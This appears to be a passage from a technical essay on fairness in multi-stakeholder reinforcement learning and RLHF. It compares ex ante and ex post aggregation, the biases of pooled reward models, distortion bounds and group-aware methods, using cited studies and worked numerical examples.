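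The compromise in the table uses curved functions for both F and G, with a parameter α that runs from 0 (ESR) to 1 (SER). At α = ½, F is essentially a square root. The toss between (9, 1) and (1, 9) then gives each person an average of (3 + 1)/2 = 2. A guaranteed (4, 4) also gives each person √4 = 2, so the two options tie.

F transforms each person's return separately, so the compromise amounts to ex ante aggregation for people who are more cautious than the real stakeholders. This isn't the same as averaging the ex ante and ex post scores. Like the ex post sum of square roots, the compromise would rank a certain 40 each above a gamble that gives both people 100 or both 0, although both prefer the gamble.

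### Checking a trained agent

A designer can check any trained agent by recording the return of each run and computing two numbers from the same records:

- the SER score, W(mean return)
- the ESR score, the mean of W(return).

During these runs, the agent should act exactly as it will after deployment, including any deliberate randomising but without the extra exploration used in training.

For a concave W, the ESR score can't exceed the SER score calculated from the same records, so a higher ESR score means there is an error in the code or the two formulas differ. In the taxi experiment, Kim and colleagues report an ESR score of 1.197 and an SER score of 1.130 for the ESR policy. The two scores therefore can't use the same logarithmic formula and scale, and one should compare policies only on the same score.

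Small samples bias the SER score, for the same reason that repeated tosses approach it only gradually. For two stakeholders and the product rule, the designer can correct the bias by subtracting the sample covariance divided by the number of runs. Max-min needs more data. Its estimate for the toss is still about 6% too low on average after 100 runs. The ESR score doesn't have this bias, although a few rare disasters can make it unreliable.

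The same bias can change what an agent learns. If the training code applies W to the average of a small batch of runs, it partly optimises ESR, and with one run per batch it optimises ESR exactly. Kim and colleagues avoid this by treating the average returns as a separate variable in the optimisation.

If the designer wanted ESR, these signs suggest that the agent learned SER:

- The SER score is far above the ESR score, and most runs strongly favour one stakeholder.
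- Changing the past rewards in the agent's input, for example from (10, 2) to (2, 10), never changes its actions.
- The agent keeps randomising between actions with very different results. Under ESR it never has to, because some deterministic policy on the augmented states is always optimal.

If the designer wanted SER, these signs suggest that the agent learned ESR:

- The two scores are close, but tossing a coin at the start of each run between two one-sided policies gives a higher SER score.
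- Another policy gives every stakeholder a higher average return but less equal results in each run.

An unpredictable environment can cause a large gap between the scores under any policy, so a gap alone isn't proof. A better test is to train one agent for each order and score both agents on each criterion. Each agent should score higher than the other on the criterion it was trained for, as the policies in the maze did. If the SER agent has the lower SER score, the designer should check the learning method for a fault, such as the one in Space Traders, before reconsidering the order.

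## Reward models built from many people's feedback

The training methods described so far need a separate reward for each stakeholder. Developers of language models usually have only a large collection of many people's judgements about which of two replies is better. The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), first combines these judgements into a single score for each reply, then trains the model to write replies that score highly.

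### Where the procedure combines people and averages outcomes

Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, set out the usual procedure, which has five steps.

1. A rater sees a prompt and two replies and picks one. In the standard Bradley–Terry model, if the replies are worth u and v to the rater, the chance of picking the first is 1/(1 + e^−(u−v)). The larger the difference, the more consistent the choice.
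2. The developer pools the choices of all raters. For each pair of replies, only the share of choices that went each way now matters. This step combines people.
3. The developer fits a reward model, which gives each reply to each prompt one number, chosen so that the differences between numbers match the pooled shares as closely as possible.
4. The language model, which is the policy here, samples its replies at random. Training raises the average score of the replies it might write, so this step averages over outcomes.
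5. Training also averages over prompts. A penalty keeps the model close to its starting version.

RLHF looks like ex post aggregation because it combines people's feedback before averaging over outcomes. As with any ex post score, the average score of a mixture of replies can't exceed that of the best reply in it, and the model keeps varying its replies mainly because of the penalty. But the welfare function in RLHF is a by-product of steps 2 and 3, whereas in ordinary ex post aggregation the designer chooses it.

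### Two populations with the same reward model

Suppose two equally large groups value three possible replies to a prompt. The first group values reply A at 9, reply B at 1 and reply C, a compromise, at 4. The second group values A at 1, B at 9 and C at 4. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the first group picks A over C 99.3% of the time and the second group 4.7% of the time, so A beats C in 52% of the pooled comparisons. B also beats C 52% of the time, and A and B tie.

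Suppose instead that everyone has the same tastes, with A and B each worth 0.08 more than C to them. The pooled shares are again 52%, 52% and 50%, so the reward model is the same.

In the second population, the model's choice of reply hardly matters. In the first, ex ante max-min selects an even mixture of A and B, while ex post max-min selects C every time. The pooled reward ranks C last and gives "always A" the same score as the even mixture. Taking a logarithm or a minimum afterwards can't fix this, because pooling has already reduced each reply to a single number.

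*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for utilities that are weighted sums of a reply's features. If all raters count equally and the developer ignores who made each choice, at most one reward model can match the pooled data, whatever mix of questions the raters answered. If the developer can weight each rater separately on each question, the same training method can recover any weighted average of the raters' utilities, but not other ways of combining them.

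Sometimes no single score fits the pooled data. Dong and colleagues give a case with three replies in which the first beats the second, the second beats the third and the third beats the first, each time with two-thirds of the choices. This can happen when three equal groups have consistent but different rankings. A single reward model can only give all three replies the same score and predict ties. A more sophisticated reward model doesn't solve this. Dong and colleagues show that distinguishing between more replies can expose more of these cycles. Three separate reward models, one for each group, would avoid the problem because each group's ranking is consistent.

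### What the pooled score measures

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the pooled reward ranks replies by Borda count, which here is how often a reply beats the others on average. The proof assumes plenty of data, a flexible reward model and raters who compare every pair equally often.

One of their examples is a chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The numbers below are illustrative, and each rater always picks the reply with the higher utility.

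| Reply | Utility to 60% of raters | Utility to 40% of raters | Average utility | Win rate with two replies | Win rate with three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay advice | 6 | 0 | 3.6 | 60% | 60% |
| Full guide to the grant | 5 | 10 | 7.0 | 40% | 70% |
| Brief mention of the grant | 4 | 5 | 4.4 | – | 20% |

If raters see only essay advice and the full guide, essay advice gets the higher reward, although the full guide has almost twice the average utility. Adding the brief mention, which is nobody's favourite, puts the full guide ahead, even though no rater has changed their mind. A welfare function scores each outcome by the utilities in it, so an extra option cannot reverse its ranking of the other two. With a pooled reward, whoever writes the candidate replies has some control over which one wins.

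The result also depends on how the language model uses the score. A model that fully maximises the two-reply reward always gives essay advice. Wojtowicz and colleagues study a model that instead chooses between two options with the probabilities that the reward model predicts. They prove that if questions are as common in use as they were in training, pooled RLHF with such a model has the same effect on each person's average welfare as drawing a random rater for every question and following that rater's choice. This model would give the full guide 40% of the time. So the same reward model can produce majority rule or something close to a fair lottery, depending on a setting that developers rarely think of as a choice about fairness.

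Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters can have an incentive to misreport their preferences when the model maximises the pooled reward. Under the random-rater rule, a rater whose choices are perfectly consistent has no reason to lie, since their answer counts only if they are drawn. But Wojtowicz and colleagues show that raters with noisy choices gain by exaggerating how strongly they feel.

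### How far pooling falls short of the sum

The order of averaging doesn't matter to a designer who only wants the highest average utility, but pooling feedback can still fall short of that goal. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the shortfall by distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility a method achieves. Utilities range from 0 to 1, and a number β describes how closely raters' choices follow them. With β = 5, a rater picks a reply worth 1 over a reply worth 0 about 99.3% of the time.

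If each rater makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β).

This is about 1.08 for β = 1, 2.5 for β = 5 and 5 for β = 10. So with β = 5, no method can guarantee more than about 40% of the achievable average.

More consistent raters make the guarantee worse because a rater's inconsistency shows how strongly they prefer a reply. Someone who slightly prefers a reply picks it a little more than half the time, and someone who strongly prefers it picks it nearly always. If both always picked it, we couldn't tell from their choices how much they cared.

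Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best possible guarantee on distortion. It looks for a random policy whose replies would not lose, on average, to any other policy's replies in a pooled vote. ("Nash" refers here to Nash equilibrium, not Nash welfare.) Ordinary RLHF does worse. Its distortion is at least about β even without the penalty for leaving the starting model, and it can grow exponentially in β when the model has to stay close to that starting point.

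These are worst cases, and a later analysis is more favorable to RLHF. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues study a version of RLHF that clips extreme rewards, and they describe RLHF in the subtitle as "a decent utilitarian aligner".

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias propose a different repair, the Sign Estimator. They start from an example in which an option is worth 1 to 70% of users and a large negative amount, say −10, to the other 30%, while the alternative is worth 0 to everyone. The average utility of the option is −2.3, but it wins about 51% of comparisons, so the pooled reward favours it. Lowering the option's value to −100 for the 30% would barely increase their influence, because they already reject it nearly every time.

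Ordinary reward training fits a model to the pooled shares. The Sign Estimator trains the model only to predict the winner of as many comparisons as possible, which requires changing one line of the training objective. Aouad and colleagues prove that the Sign Estimator ranks options by average utility if people's tastes are spread symmetrically around the average, because the option with the higher average utility then wins more than half the time. Tastes in their opening example aren't symmetric, and the Sign Estimator also gets the ranking wrong there because the harmful option wins 51% of comparisons.

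The method did better than RLHF in a test where symmetry wasn't guaranteed. Aouad and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to simulate 200 people, based on real survey answers, and compared their preferences over 43,834 pairs of replies. The angle between the estimated and true average preferences was 41°, compared with 63° for RLHF, and the two disagreed on under 8% of pairs, compared with about 13% for RLHF. This helps a designer who wants to sum people's preferences. The method doesn't help with max-min or Nash welfare because, like RLHF, it produces a single number for each reply.

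### Keeping more than one number for each reply

Siththaranjan and colleagues estimate a distribution of scores for each reply. A designer can then penalise replies with widely spread scores, which resembles ex post aggregation because it marks down each divisive reply separately. In their experiment on chatbot replies, the conflict came from combining two objectives, as raters had judged one part of the data for helpfulness and the other for harmlessness. Penalising spread made the reward model much less likely to prefer replies that complied with "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

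This method has two limits as a fairness rule. A wide spread can also come from raters who choose inconsistently, as in the two populations with the same pooled shares. The distribution also doesn't record which group gave which score, and ex ante aggregation requires tracking each group's scores across replies. Replies A and B both have one score of 9 and one of 1, so the designer can't tell from the distributions that alternating between them would even out the groups' average scores.

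Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues proposed MaxMin-RLHF in 2024 to keep track of groups of raters. Aouad and colleagues describe its first stage as an algorithm that alternates between sorting raters into groups with similar tastes and fitting a reward model to each group. The second stage trains one policy to maximise the lowest expected reward of any group, which is ex ante max-min. An ex post version would take the lowest group score for each reply and then average over replies. For the three replies above, the ex ante rule mixes A and B equally and scores 5, while the ex post rule always gives C and scores 4.

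The penalty for diverging from the starting model reduces this contrast. If that model produces the three replies equally often and one unit of penalty cancels one unit of reward, the ex ante policy produces A and B 42% of the time each and C 16% of the time. The ex post policy produces C about 91% of the time.

Ex post designs are easier to build. The lowest group score is a single number for each reply, so a developer can put it into ordinary RLHF software in place of the pooled reward. The same is true if the developer transforms each group's score and adds the results, although the strength of the transformation matters:

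| Transformation | Total for A or B | Total for C | Preferred reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 8 | A or B |
| Square root | 4 | 4 | Tie |
| Logarithm | 2.20 | 2.77 | C |

The ex ante version has to track each group's average during training and shift weight towards the group that is behind. As with other ex ante objectives, a fixed weighted sum isn't enough, because even equal weights would let the model write A every time. The penalty happens to help, since it favours spreading the replies out.

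Both versions depend on the absolute level of each group's scores, which comparisons don't determine. Adding 8 to every score in the second group's reward model changes none of its predictions, because only differences affect choices. But the replies then score (9, 9), (1, 17) and (4, 12), and max-min picks A every time in either order. The constant can even differ from prompt to prompt. Ordinary RLHF isn't affected, because the constant cancels when the model compares replies to the same prompt. A max-min designer must choose a zero point, for example by measuring each group's gain over the starting model's replies, and then defend the assumption that those replies serve all groups equally well.

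Finding the groups is also difficult. When Aouad and colleagues tried the sorting algorithm on their simulated raters, sorting them into two groups gave better estimates of average utility than pooling them, but three or five groups gave worse estimates than two. A small minority may therefore never get its own reward model.

### What one user would call fair

The pair (9, 1) lists what reply A would be worth to a user from the first group and to a user from the second. Only one of those users is present in a private chat, so the pair doesn't describe an unequal outcome between two people, even though it looks like one. Ex post max-min still treats it that way, so it penalizes A for harming someone who will never see the reply.

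A user who doesn't know which reply is coming expects 5 from the even mixture and 4 from the compromise. If the numbers are von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, users in both groups prefer the mixture. But half of them will get a reply worth 1, and because they can't see the odds, it will look as though the developer wrote it for the other group. Telling them they had an even chance of a better reply is a weak defence if they asked only once. It is more convincing to users who ask regularly or can regenerate the reply for free.

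Still, it's odd to toss a coin if the system could find out which group a user belongs to. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) proposes giving different groups different mixtures of replies. In the running example, the first group would always get A and the second always B, so everyone would get 9 and the two orders would no longer conflict.

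The groups may overlap, which makes the problem harder because someone who is both young and a doctor can receive only one mixture. The algorithm is designed to give every group at least the distortion guarantee that Nash learning gives the whole population. It measures each group against the best fixed mixture for that group. In a test on human ratings of four coffees, the worst-served group's distortion averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning, so that group got roughly 93% of its benchmark rather than 78%.

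The guarantee is for a group's average, so it doesn't protect an unusual member. The method also requires the system to know which group each person belongs to when it replies. But for private replies, the method removes more unfairness than either order of averaging could, and a designer should probably try it first.

### Statements that everyone has to share

Personalising doesn't help if a whole group must share one text. Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, study how to write one statement for people with different opinions on an issue. For each person, they prompt a language model with that person's opinion and use the probability it assigns to a statement as the person's utility.

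They build two systems. One is a random policy that maximises ex ante Nash welfare, the product of people's expected utilities. They prove that this policy is in the "ex ante core". A random policy is in the core if no group, using only its proportional share of the probability, could make one of its members better off without making another member worse off. For example, a group containing half the people could control half the probability and would have to leave the rest unused.

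In the running example with two people, an even mixture of A and B gives each person an expected 5. Someone who left with half the probability and put it all on their favourite statement would get only 4.5, so neither would leave. The certain compromise gives each person 4, so both would leave. The core is therefore demanding enough to rule out the compromise, which most people would call a consensus.

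The other system writes a single statement and tries to maximise the utility of the person who likes it least, so here it would choose C. A guaranteed result scores the same in either order, so the practical difference is whether the designer allows a lottery. The random policy uses probabilities as utilities, while the single-statement system uses their logarithms. This doesn't change which single statement is best for the worst-off person, but it would change the averages for a lottery, so the two systems' scores aren't directly comparable.

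Blair and Larson tested the random policy on artificial problems with 81 possible statements. No group could gain by leaving under this policy, but groups could under a policy that maximised the sum. They tested the single-statement system on three real discussions, using Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model. They scored each statement by how improbable it was under the model representing the least satisfied person, with lower scores being better. Their best search method averaged 2.87, compared with 6.35 for picking the best of four ordinary drafts. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, which drafts whole statements and then uses a voting procedure, averaged 15.69.

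The last comparison is biased towards the new method, because a different model wrote the Habermas Machine's statements and the search directly optimised the measure. The measure is also a rough guide to opinion, since Blair and Larson found that its correlation with the ratings of 42 people who had written about abortion was positive but fairly low. They recommend treating the statements as material for further discussion rather than as decisions. This also makes a lottery more acceptable, because a group that reads several one-sided drafts can still write its own compromise.

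### Averaging over prompts

The same dispute arises over averaging across prompts, because a model answers many of them. Suppose two prompts are equally common and each allows the same three replies. The designer can take the minimum over groups after averaging over all prompts and replies, for each prompt after averaging over its replies, or for each reply before any averaging.

| Policy | After averaging everything | For each prompt, then averaged | For each reply, then averaged |
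|---|---|---|---|
| A to one prompt, B to the other | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| A or B at random, for both prompts | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Always C | 4 | 4 | 4 |

MaxMin-RLHF averages each group's reward over all prompts and replies before taking the minimum across groups. It could therefore give a high score to a model that always sides with one group on taxes and with the other on immigration. That trade may be reasonable between two political parties, but it is a poor one if the prompts are about cooking and medicine, since good recipes don't make up for bad medical advice. Averaging only over replies, then taking the minimum for each prompt, avoids such trades and still allows the model to vary its replies. If groups ask different questions, a designer should average each group's score over the prompts that its own members send.

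Wojtowicz and colleagues also average over all the prompts the model will face. They define a person's welfare as that person's average gain compared with a random choice between the two options. A designer can maximise total welfare while guaranteeing each person a minimum, and setting that minimum as high as everyone can reach gives ex ante max-min. The solution is a weighted sum that gives extra weight to the people who would otherwise fall below the minimum.

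They applied this to data from 2,387 people who had compared language-model replies. When the model maximised the sum, used pooled RLHF or followed a random rater, some people ended up worse off than if it had chosen at random. Floors prevented this but lowered average welfare, and most of that loss came from a small number of people whose preferences conflicted with everyone else's.

The conflict was milder in data on kidney allocation, where people chose between two patients described by features such as years on the waiting list and life years gained. They mostly agreed on which features should count in a patient's favour but disagreed about how much. Following a random person's choice on each question fell 15.7% short of the best achievable total for kidneys, compared with 26.0% for language-model replies. A more flexible model predicted the kidney choices slightly better than one that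 assumes utilities are weighted sums of features, but using the simpler model reduced welfare by only about 1%.

The "welfare" in the kidney data is that of the survey respondents, not the patients. A floor ensures that the system doesn't go against any respondent's opinions too often across the whole set of cases. It gives no such guarantee to patients, because each needs a kidney once and can't average that result with anyone else's. To protect patients, a designer would have to treat them as the stakeholders, estimate what each possible allocation is worth to them, and then choose between fair chances and fair results.
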